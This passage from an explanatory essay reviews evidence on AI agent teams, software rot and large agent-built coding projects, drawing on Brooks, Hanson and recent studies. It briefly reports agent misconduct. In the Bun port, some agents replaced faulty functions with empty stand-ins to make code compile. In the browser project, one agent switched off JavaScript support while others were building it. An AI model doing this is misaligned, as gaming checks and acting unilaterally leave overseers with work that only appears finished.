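(1 − d) + d/n + c × n(n − 1)/2

If c is 0.01 and 90% of the job is divisible, five agents finish it in 38% of the original time, and adding more agents makes it slower. If only 10% is divisible, no team saves more than 4% of the time, and five agents take 2% longer than one. These numbers are only illustrative, but whether the time spent on coordination is worthwhile depends on how much of the job is divisible.

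Software repair fell between the two extremes. Kim and colleagues think teams added nothing there because a single agent already did well. They propose a rule that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. This result held up best in their statistical model, but the evidence comes from only six sets of tasks. They ran only 20 tasks per combination for software repair and the command line, so each success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

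They also report that separate agents amplified errors 17-fold and centralised teams only about fourfold. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra computation that poor coordination caused. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

Kim and colleagues also gave every arrangement the same total computing budget, so a team of four had much less for each agent than an agent working alone. This is the right comparison for someone deciding how to use a fixed budget. But a laboratory that adds agents usually adds computing power as well, and hopes to finish sooner. The experiment held the budget fixed and counted only successes, so it can't measure the benefit of extra computing power or of finishing sooner, and it gives no direct estimate of the parallelisation penalty.

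### Two agents, one codebase

Programmers often get in each other's way, while agents working on a financial analysis seldom do. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this difficulty, using 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks their reference solutions conflict, usually because both change the same passages. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can exchange messages at any time. At the end, a program merges their work, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features.

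Pairs of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks, paired agents had effort to spare for coordination, and on the hardest tasks, even a single agent usually failed.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents that announced a plan in their first message had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. But knowing which lines a partner will edit is not enough. One pair agreed on who would edit what but failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

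Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the rest it communicated badly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. An agent could not easily check a promise because it had no access to its partner's copy of the code.

That last problem comes partly from the test's design. Human programmers can usually look at a colleague's unfinished code, and a company can have its agents share their work every few minutes or put one agent in charge of the design. Khatua and colleagues left out such arrangements to see how well the models coordinate unaided. Their result therefore supports organising agents carefully, but it is weaker evidence about what a well-organised team can achieve. They say that human teams, by contrast, usually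 gain from extra members, but they tested only agents.

### How many agents

In a smaller experiment on 46 of the tasks, Khatua and colleagues increased the number of agents. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be likely even with good coordination if each added agent brings another feature that has to work. If every agent's part worked independently with the same probability, the two-agent result would imply 57% success for three agents and 47% for four. If instead every pair of agents had the same independent chance of being compatible, the two-agent result would imply 32% and 10%, because three agents make three pairs and four make six. The actual results lie between these predictions, so the losses grew faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of pairs.

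Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents on web research, using two Google models. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, and the stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best with fewer. Across their experiments, the total number of reasoning steps grew roughly as team size to the power 1.7, so doubling a large team more than triples the steps. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has too little left for its own work.

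*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a best size of about eight agents for building web applications, but it uses a different measure, the amount of text each agent processes. This amount fell until the team had about eight agents, then rose. A fall is expected when more agents share one job. The total amount of text, which determines the cost, kept rising as the team grew. Eight may therefore be neither the cheapest size nor the one that produces the best applications.

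Teams worked best with five to eight members, but that doesn't limit the size of Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary company, which has 200,000 researchers. A single web question or a small application can be divided into only a few parts, while a laboratory has thousands of separate questions and could give each one to a team of five.

### From fixed tasks to research

Nearly all the models in the team experiments were released in 2025, and the results may not hold for later models. Coordination could improve quickly if developers train agents to work together, as Khatua and colleagues recommend. Better models could also make teams look less useful on a fixed test, because other agents can add little when a single agent already passes most of it. But people with better agents can choose harder problems, on which one agent again fails often enough for a team to help.

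Unlike a research programme, all these tests also had a definition of success that someone had settled beforehand. Kim's and Khatua's agents received a defined task and worked on it for minutes or hours, whereas researchers spend much of their effort choosing the question and may learn only months later that they chose badly. Trammell's proposed experiment with growing groups of agents would come closer to measuring what forecasters need, but it too begins after a person has decided what to work on, which Brooks considered the hardest part of the work.

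## Studies of how code ages

In most experiments with programmers and agents, researchers stopped measuring once the code passed its tests or project maintainers accepted it. Much of the cost of software comes after that, when people change the code. If every change makes a system harder to change again, AI developers will have to keep replacing their systems, and code that agents write quickly may slow down whoever works on it later.

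### Why changed systems become harder to change

Although stored code doesn't wear out, a system that has been modified many times tends to become harder to change usefully. This is called software rot, and it comes largely from dependencies between the system's parts. Suppose a shop's program keeps every price in dollars and the shop begins to sell in Japan. A programmer adds a currency to each price, but the parts that total a bill, print a receipt and calculate tax were all written for dollars, so the programmer has to change them too. The new tax calculation may then affect the annual accounts.

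Hanson describes such cascades of changes in the Overcoming Bias post *How Does Brain Code Differ?* A little arithmetic shows how their cost can grow. If each change forces m further changes on average, and m is below 1, one intended change leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

That is 2 changes when m is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. In this rough picture, a program can gather dependencies for years without much trouble and then quickly become very hard to change. Modularity helps by keeping m low.

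An early design can also become fixed because, in Hanson's terms, an architecture gets harder to change as people add content that fits it. For example, programmers once saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. The format was easy to change at first, but by the 1990s many records and programs relied on it, and companies spent years before 2000 finding and correcting them.

### Later tests of Lehman's laws

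Lehman's law of increasing complexity describes this kind of decline. Lehman first stated his laws in 1974, using data on OS/360. According to Derek Jones, a critic of the laws, these were the only public data of their kind. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) found in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* that Lehman kept revising the laws until 1996 and that most studies testing them appeared after that.

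Lehman at first limited his laws to large programs, but he had no clear threshold for "large", and programs of similar size could behave differently. By 1980 he had instead limited them to programs that reflect some part of the world. This excludes programs that only have to meet a fixed mathematical specification, because they are finished once they are correct.

Most of the apparent exceptions in the review by Herraiz and colleagues are open-source projects. In 2000, Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had grown faster and faster for years, although Lehman expected growing complexity to slow a program's growth. In a 2010 study of 810 versions of the kernel spanning 14 years, Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson found support for the laws about growth, but they also found that the average function (a named block of code that does one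 job) had become simpler, mainly because developers kept adding small ones.

The kernel's total complexity could rise while its average function became simpler, so the result of testing the law depends on which measure researchers use. A tidy old program contradicts the law only if researchers can show that nobody worked to keep it tidy. Forecasters can be fairly confident that useful programs will keep changing and growing, but they have no established rate of decay.

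### Hanson's forecast and Lemire's counterexamples

Hanson expects AI systems to rot too. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that most complex systems, including companies, brains and programs, lose flexibility as they adapt. He adds that a machine learning system trained in one field usually has more trouble learning a very different one. Programmers can slow rot by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. But he thinks those who claim to have stopped rot mostly had small systems, stable conditions or enormous budgets for redesign.

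He therefore doubts that a superintelligence could keep improving itself forever. In his book *The Age of Em*, about an economy of brain emulations, he guessed that each emulation would become fragile after a few centuries of experience and that people would replace it with a copy of a young mind. He accepts that species able to live in many environments are one exception to his rule, since they have gone on adapting for eons. He suspects that evolution has used a lot of resources to achieve this, because if preventing decay took few resources, individual animals would probably not age either.

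The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015). He accepted that neglected software stops working as the systems around it change, but not that updates damage it. His main counterexamples were Linux and Apache, a widely used web server. More than 14,000 programmers had contributed to the Linux kernel, which had over 20 million lines of code. Linux began as a way to run Unix on one kind of personal computer and later became the basis of Android phones.

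Lemire credited modularity, along with better testing and other tools. If a phone has no sound, a programmer can look at the few thousand lines of the sound driver and ignore the millions of others. He also argued that start-ups could not build so cheaply on old databases and web servers if those had become inflexible. Hanson's theory implies that heavily developed software should age faster than software that people seldom change, but Lemire believed the opposite. He saw no reason why an AI could not keep learning almost indefinitely.

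Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Software Rot?* that systems like these grow old and large because they keep their core architecture. Starting again is too much trouble if that architecture suits a stable problem, but people mostly have to start from scratch when conditions call for a different one. He noted that people start over too often for the cause to be young programmers' taste for writing new code, which was Lemire's explanation.

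The history of Linux partly supports Hanson. Godfrey and Tu found that drivers made up more than half of the kernel. Drivers are content in Hanson's sense, because developers can add one for a new printer without redesigning the rest. But his reply is hard to test unless someone decides in advance which problems count as stable. Linux has moved from desktop computers to phones and supercomputers, so it isn't obvious that it has faced only one problem. Lemire's examples refute a law that all software must decline, but they don't show how often it does, because Linux and Apache are famous partly for having lasted.

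A reader of Lemire's post wondered how much of the original Linux or Apache code was still in use. He suggested that an AI might survive in the same way, with all of its original code eventually replaced. Whether gradual replacement takes less work than starting again matters more for a forecast of AI progress than whether the result counts as the same system.

### Code written by code

Hanson thinks of the brain as code that evolution wrote, and of ordinary software as code that brains wrote. He calls code written by that software "code-cubed" and expects it to be more modular than ordinary software, less well organised and quicker to rot.

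He argues that because brains are hard to enlarge, evolution had to keep reorganising what was already there, which produced a dense but well-integrated system. A programmer can open an empty file instead, and so writes new, separate code and works less on organising it. A program can produce code even faster and has plenty of memory, so it needs to reuse and reorganise code even less.

Hanson's example was the compiler, which translates a programmer's source code into instructions for a machine. When the source changes, programmers run the compiler again and discard its old output. One of his readers gave the example of code that tools generate from a database's structure. Programmers rarely edit this code; they regenerate it when the structure changes.

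Language models are an imperfect test of this prediction. They can write code quickly and cheaply, as compilers do, which by Hanson's argument should make the code poorly organised. But he also reasoned that code-cubed would lack coherence because the programs that write it are modular and poorly integrated. A trained network is densely interconnected, which is closer to his description of a brain, and it has learned from code that people wrote.

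### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI's effect on existing projects, examined Cursor, the code editor that most developers chose in METR's first trial. It identified 806 open-source projects with Cursor settings files and used the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. It matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones without such files and compared the two groups' monthly changes between January 2024 and August 2025.

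| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Number of saved changes (commits) | No clear effect |
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
| Complexity of the code | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | No clear effect |

Projects added several times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. He et al. give the rise in complexity as 25% elsewhere in the paper, so its exact size is uncertain.

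Most of the increase probably happened because the projects had grown. After He and colleagues adjusted for the amount of code, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Longer programs are usually harder to maintain whoever wrote them, but a 9% difference is a much milder criticism of AI-written code than 42%.

He and colleagues also estimated how complexity affects later work. Their fitted exponent of −0.718 implies that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines developers add the next month by about 39%, although they report 64.5%. With the same exponent, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%. That is far too little to cancel the gain they attribute to Cursor, so they suggest that many developers tried it, became frustrated and stopped. Projects continued to add more code in months when developers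 were still editing Cursor's settings, which supports this explanation.

A settings file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much of the code it wrote. Nearly half of the adopting projects also had signs of other AI tools. Both problems probably make the measured effects smaller than the effects of heavy use. The measured effects were larger when the researchers looked only at projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code.

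### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each given in stages, to study code that agents write without a person's help. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone may have to rewrite much of it. At every stage, the agent sees its earlier code and the new requirements, but not its earlier reasoning or the tests.

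Orlanski and colleagues measured how much complexity had collected in a few complicated functions. The complexity of a function is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. They gave each function a weight,

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

and defined erosion as the share of total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. One 100-line function with a complexity of 20 weighs 200, whereas ten 10-line functions with a complexity of 2 weigh about 63 together. A program that contained all eleven would have an erosion of 200/263, or 76%. A separate measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code.

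Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in about 76%. On average, the number of highly complex functions in a program rose from about 4 to 24. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to a program's main function until it had grown from 38 lines to 240. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem, and the best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 15% of the stages.

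The agents' code also looked worse than the code in 473 open-source Python projects:

| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The difference in the rate of decline is less certain than the difference in level, because the steps aren't equivalent. Each agent step added a whole new set of features to a young program. For the open-source projects, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 saved changes from each history, so a step could cover very different amounts of work, often on a mature program.

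When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average. Quality still usually declined from stage to stage. GPT-5.5 also passed every test at only 9% of stages, down from 15%. If tangled code had been the main reason for failure, tidier code should have passed more tests. Over a few stages, erosion may be more a sign of later problems than a cause of immediate failure.

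These results only partly support Hanson's prediction about code-cubed. The code was poorly organised and got worse quickly, but the agents tended to put new logic into existing functions, whereas he expected more modularity.

### New developers on AI-assisted code

Both studies of AI-written code relied on automatic measures of quality. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintainability more directly, by asking people to change the code. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. New participants then each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

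The new participants took about the same time whether or not the original developer had used AI, and the quality of their code did not clearly differ. Borg and colleagues concluded that any benefit was small and very uncertain. They found signs of slightly better code when the original developer used AI habitually. They measured quality partly with a score from CodeScene, a company that employs Borg.

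This result seems to conflict with the decline in the Cursor projects and in SlopCodeBench, but Borg's experiment covered only one round of changes, so a cascade that needs many accumulated dependencies would hardly have begun. The developers also used the assistants of late 2024, before coding agents were common, and most were professionals who could reject a bad suggestion. The studies together suggest that AI assistance does not always make code harder to change, but can do so over repeated changes without careful supervision.

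The studies' results also differ on duplicated code. He et al. found no clear increase in duplicated lines, whereas duplication in the agents' programs roughly doubled as the programs grew. Human developers in He et al.'s study may have removed copies or stopped agents from making them, but the two studies also defined duplication differently. The best test of whether AI-written code deteriorates faster would be to follow the same code for several years and measure how long each new change takes, which nobody has done yet.

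### Whether a trained model ages

Lehman's law of continuing change implies that a trained model will become outdated. In 2022, Daniel Vela and colleagues trained standard machine learning models on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and found that accuracy got worse over time in 91% of cases. Developers can respond by training on newer data.

Repeatedly retraining a network can reduce its ability to learn, as Hanson's theory would suggest. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. But the researchers largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random values. This is strong evidence that a network can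 age, but also that the cause may have a simple remedy. The networks were far smaller than a foundation model. Developers of foundation models can also start again from random weights if they can afford the computing power.

The software around a model can age in more familiar ways. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the technical debt of machine learning systems, which is the later work created by choosing a quicker solution now. They summarized one cause as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if a spam filter stops using the sender's country, training will change how much weight it gives its other inputs. Dividing the program into modules doesn't remove this dependence, because the trained model still combines the inputs.

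Sculley and colleagues also warned against correcting one model with another. A team might adapt a spam filter for a new customer by training a small model to fix the filter's mistakes. When someone later improves the filter, the small model still corrects for the old mistakes, so the combined system can get worse. The researchers also estimated that a mature system might be 5% machine learning code and 95% code connecting it to everything else. Their evidence was experience at one company, so it is more useful for identifying causes than for predicting costs.

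Foundation models have removed some of this work, since one model can replace many small ones, but they have created similar dependencies. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A product that fed these answers directly into another program would have stopped working, even though the model had not become that much worse at programming.

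Instructions, tests and tools that a company has adjusted to one AI model are content in Hanson's sense, and the model is part of the architecture. When the model's developer withdraws it, the company has to check all those instructions, tests and tools again.

### Cheap rewriting and unrecorded knowledge

Code rot is expensive partly because replacing a system is expensive. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an essay by a programmer with almost 15 years' experience, presents the argument that technical debt could stop mattering if agents become good enough to rewrite almost any program overnight. It also expresses doubts about this argument.

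A simple model shows how much cheaper rewriting could help. Suppose a rewrite costs R, and the extra cost of working on ageing code rises by g every year until the next rewrite. A company that rewrites every T years pays an average yearly cost of

R/T + gT/2

Rewriting the code every √(2R/g) years minimizes the work caused by rot, which then comes to √(2Rg) a year. If R is 8 person-years and g is 1, the company should rewrite every four years, and rot takes up 4 person-years of work a year. If a rewrite took a hundredth of the work, the best interval would be about five months and rot would take up 0.4 person-years a year. Even if agents' code also aged five times as fast, the total would be only 0.9.

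These invented numbers assume that agents can do every part of a rewrite cheaply. Joel Spolsky, a software developer and writer, gave the classic warning against rewriting, which Surfing Complexity (2022) quotes. He pointed out that people have used and tested old code and fixed many of its bugs. An odd-looking line may be there because a customer's printer failed without it. Someone who rewrites the code may leave that line out and have to discover the problem again.

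The essay on software automation explains why agents may not be able to recover such knowledge. Code doesn't record why a team rejected another design, what it decided in a meeting or which slow page its customers will tolerate. Experienced staff may not know that they rely on these facts until a task brings them to mind, so they can't write them all down. If recovering this knowledge makes up a tenth of the work of a rewrite and agents can't help with it, R in the example can't fall below 0.8. Rot then takes up at least 1.3 person-years of work a year, or 2.8 if the code ages five times as fast.

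Hanson is also sceptical of complete rewrites, according to Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, because people keep changing the old system while the new one is unfinished. This objection weakens as rewriting gets faster, because the old system has less time to change. Faster rewriting doesn't reduce the problem of missing knowledge in the same way. A compiler can safely rebuild its output because the source code specifies everything the program must do, but many old systems have no complete specification other than their own code.

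Agents may also leave better records than people. A company can keep agents' instructions, messages and reasoning for later agents to search. Developers can turn other knowledge into automatic checks. Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*. Over 12 weeks, one of them, an experienced engineer, used agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he added a check to catch it or changed the design to rule it out. The project ended with 420,000 lines of product code and 1.16 million lines of tests, checks, documentation and tools for the agents.

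That is nearly three lines of support for every line of product, and someone has to maintain the support too. Twelve weeks is also too short to find out whether the system will stay easy to change. But tests and checks can outlast the code they were written for, so a team that rewrites its product can keep much of what it has learned. Tests and checks guard only against problems someone has noticed, and Davis and colleagues concluded that the scarce skill was recognising which failures called for a new check.

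## Reports from large agent-built projects and from companies

An engineer who directs a few agents can still decide how the parts of a program fit together. When dozens or thousands of agents change the same code at the same time, nobody can follow every change, and by Brooks's reasoning, integrating the changes should take a great deal of work. Three projects published in 2026 had agents work together on a much larger scale than in the experiments with small teams.

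### A C compiler from sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

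Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. No agent was in charge, and the agents couldn't message each other. Each picked whatever problem seemed the obvious next step and claimed it by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the second had to choose again. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and a fresh session began. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were wrong.

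Dividing the work among 16 agents went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is in effect one enormous test. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so the extra agents didn't help.

Carlini got round this by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. He had a program compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, so different agents could look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

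Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop this, but he still couldn't get the agents to remove several limitations. The compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It also uses GCC to compile one piece of code needed to start Linux on some machines, because its own version was more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.

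### Cursor's browser

A month earlier, Lin had reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents at Cursor, the code editor company, wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. In Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin said the number of agents peaked at about 2,000.

Lin's first arrangement resembled Carlini's. Agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. They held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Under the parallelisation penalty, where twenty agents do the work of 20^λ agents, this puts λ between 0.23 and 0.37, below the 0.4 that some forecasters treat as about the lowest plausible value. Removing the locks helped, but the agents then made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

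He got much further by giving the agents different roles. A planner divided the browser into areas, created more planners for the large ones and wrote tasks. Each worker did one task on its own copy of the code and reported to the planner that assigned it. Workers never communicated with each other. A tree of 2,000 agents has 1,999 links, compared with 1,999,000 if every agent had to coordinate with every other.

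The tree removed most of the messages, but the agents still shared one body of code. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes two attempts to control its quality centrally. First, an "integrator" agent had to approve every change, but it became a bottleneck and he removed it. He also required the code to be free of errors before each change was saved, so one typing mistake could halt all work while many agents rushed to fix it. When he allowed small errors, they appeared and disappeared at a steady rate, and the work went much faster.

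Lin says the final arrangement scales linearly, but he means the amount of text the agents process, and doubling that need not double progress on the browser. Even so, extra agents running the same kind of model added almost nothing at first, while the final arrangement kept hundreds busy. That fits Trammell's view that the number of useful researchers depends on the means of dividing their work. It is also a reason to distrust any single value of λ for teams of agents.

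Lin wrote the opening instructions for each run. After that he could stop the agents but not redirect them. The finished browser loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly and without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. An agent had switched off JavaScript support while others were still working on it. The agents had also used existing libraries for parts that Lin thought they should perhaps have written themselves.

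Others were less impressed by the code. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) pointed to failed automatic builds and to reports that outsiders got dozens of errors when they tried to compile the browser. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) counted over 3 million lines and gave the architecture 2.1 out of 5 because its parts were so tightly connected. It estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. Software Improvement Group sells the tool that produced these scores, and Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment. The criticism is still relevant to Brooks's rule, because a team that tolerates errors and tight connections has postponed some of the work of integration, and the figure of a million lines in a week doesn't include that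 work.

An early version of Lin's browser had a design that could not be extended into a full browser, which he blamed on his own instructions. In a later run, the agents split the code into many self-contained modules. This left it badly broken, but they got it working again within a few days. They then worked several times faster because they spent less time waiting for code to compile. The change was not as hard as Hanson expects changes of architecture to be, but the browser was only weeks old and nobody depended on it.

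### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May, with about 64 running at the peak. They used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, at a cost of about $165,000. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Sumner works there.

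Sumner first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but none of the writing agent's reasoning. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days, and when he saw a mistake, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of the code.

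Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a copy of the code began to undo each other's unsaved work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the agents among four copies. The translated code then produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which he divided among the agents by module. When told to get every module to compile, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so he added a rule that the reviewing agents should reject suspicious workarounds.

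The team used Bun's tests, which make more than a million separate checks, to determine whether the port worked. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the same ones ran on the old program and the new one. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Users and developers later found 19 new faults, mostly where code that looks the same in Zig and Rust behaves differently, and the team fixed them all.

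Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, so the agents were roughly 33 times as fast in calendar time. The speed-up is smaller if the time until release is included. Anthropic put the new Bun into its own product, Claude Code, in mid-June. But Willison (2026) noted on 19 July, 66 days after Sumner merged the port, that Bun's latest regular release was still the one from 12 May, written in Zig. If a port by hand would have needed as long between merging and release, the whole job took at least 77 days instead of 431, and the speed-up is at most 5.6 times. The team also spent those weeks on security reviews and improvements that it might have skipped, so the true figure is uncertain.

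### Why a known target helps

| | C compiler | Browser | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100,000 lines | 1 to 3 million lines, depending on the count | About 780,000 lines by July |
| Time | 2 weeks | About 1 week | 11 days |
| Agents at the peak | 16 | About 2,000 | About 64 |
| Cost of running the models | Just under $20,000 | Several million dollars, by an outside estimate | About $165,000 |
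| Known target | GCC and standard tests | Published web standards and reference images | The Zig program and its tests |
| State when announced | Works, with gaps | Loads some pages | In use at Anthropic |

The more exactly someone had already specified the result, the better the projects turned out. This is partly because an existing program contains thousands of settled decisions about how its parts connect. Two agents translating different files of Bun didn't need to agree on what values the files would exchange, because the original Zig code already defined them. In CooperBench, pairs of agents adding new features often failed to agree on this.

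With a known target, developers can also divide the work and locate faults. Each failing test is a separate job, and an agent can tell on its own whether it has finished. Carlini's 16 agents stopped being useful when they ran out of separate tests and became useful again when GCC supplied more.

Web standards specify what a browser should do but not what matters most. Lin's agents worked in depth on features that hardly any page uses, and he had to tell them explicitly that pages should load quickly. In Liang's terms, the share of decisions that only a person could supply was close to zero for the Bun port and larger for the browser. Chris Lattner, who created the language Swift and LLVM, a widely used framework for building compilers, drew a similar lesson from Carlini's compiler. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises Lattner's review as saying that translating and rewriting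 programs is becoming work for AI, which makes design more important.

Running the models cost about 20 cents per line of finished code for both the compiler and Bun, although Bun is nearly eight times as large. With Boehm's exponent of 1.20, each line of Bun would have cost about 50% more than each line of the compiler. This is only weak evidence that agents avoid the usual rise in cost per line as programs grow, because the Bun port used a newer model and left the agents far less to decide.

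Unlike the Bun port, the accessibility system that Davis and colleagues studied had no mature program for the agents to imitate. One engineer and his agents produced about 5,000 lines of product code a day, compared with about 70,000 for the Bun port. He had fewer agents, so the comparison is rough. His pace fell when he moved from adding features to making the system dependable.

### Which projects get published

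These projects are a selected sample. Anthropic and Cursor sell coding agents, so both have good reason to publish successes. Lin chose a browser partly because it is well specified. Carlini had given earlier models the compiler task, and Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large test suites, though it still failed on large real programs. Sumner set aside a week to see whether a port was possible and didn't expect it to work. He might not have written about it if it had failed.

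Even Cursor's own projects got unequal attention. The Decoder lists a Windows 7 emulator of 1.2 million lines and a copy of Excel of 1.6 million, both still in progress when the browser became news. Nobody outside the companies knows how many projects were attempted, so three published successes could be three out of four or three out of a hundred. The published cases are good evidence that agents can integrate a large program under favourable conditions, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

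### From more code to more releases

Records of ordinary developers avoid this problem and can show how much of the extra code turns into finished software. Brooks's rule of thumb is that coding takes one sixth of a project's schedule, so even instantaneous coding would make the project only 1.2 times as fast.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who hadn't and compared the two groups afterwards.

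| Measure | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code, with autocomplete | 40% |
| Saved changes, with interactive agents as well | 140% |
| Saved changes, with autonomous agents as well | 180% |
| Projects, with all three | 50% |
| Releases, with all three | 30% |

If 180% more saved changes means that coding went 2.8 times as fast, Brooks's rule that coding takes a sixth of the work predicts only 12% more output. Output actually rose 30%, which is more than the 20% the rule would allow even if coding were instant. For Amdahl's formula to give 30%, AI would have to speed up about 36% of the work by the same factor. Either coding takes more than a sixth of these developers' time or AI also helps with testing and planning. Brooks's fraction seems too low here, but his conclusion that faster coding alone brings modest gains holds up well.

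Demirer and his colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. At that elasticity, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. This calculation applies the production function that economists use for research labour and computing power, with equal weights chosen only for illustration. The elasticity estimate is for the tools of the period, and agents that could test and release software by themselves would change it.

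In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise. According to MIT Sloan, downloads and user reviews did not keep pace either. This is weaker evidence of a bottleneck in production, because people have limited time for apps and total usage could stay flat even if every new app were excellent.

### Who checks the code

One human bottleneck is review, in which a second developer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate", a target of doubling output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of proposed changes. The number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

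The company coped partly by accepting more changes without human review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, about nine times as many went through without a human reviewer. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first review to acceptance.

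Developers accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes, even though the AI-written ones were larger. This is reassuring only if reviewers were as careful as before, but each reviewer now had about twice as many changes to review.

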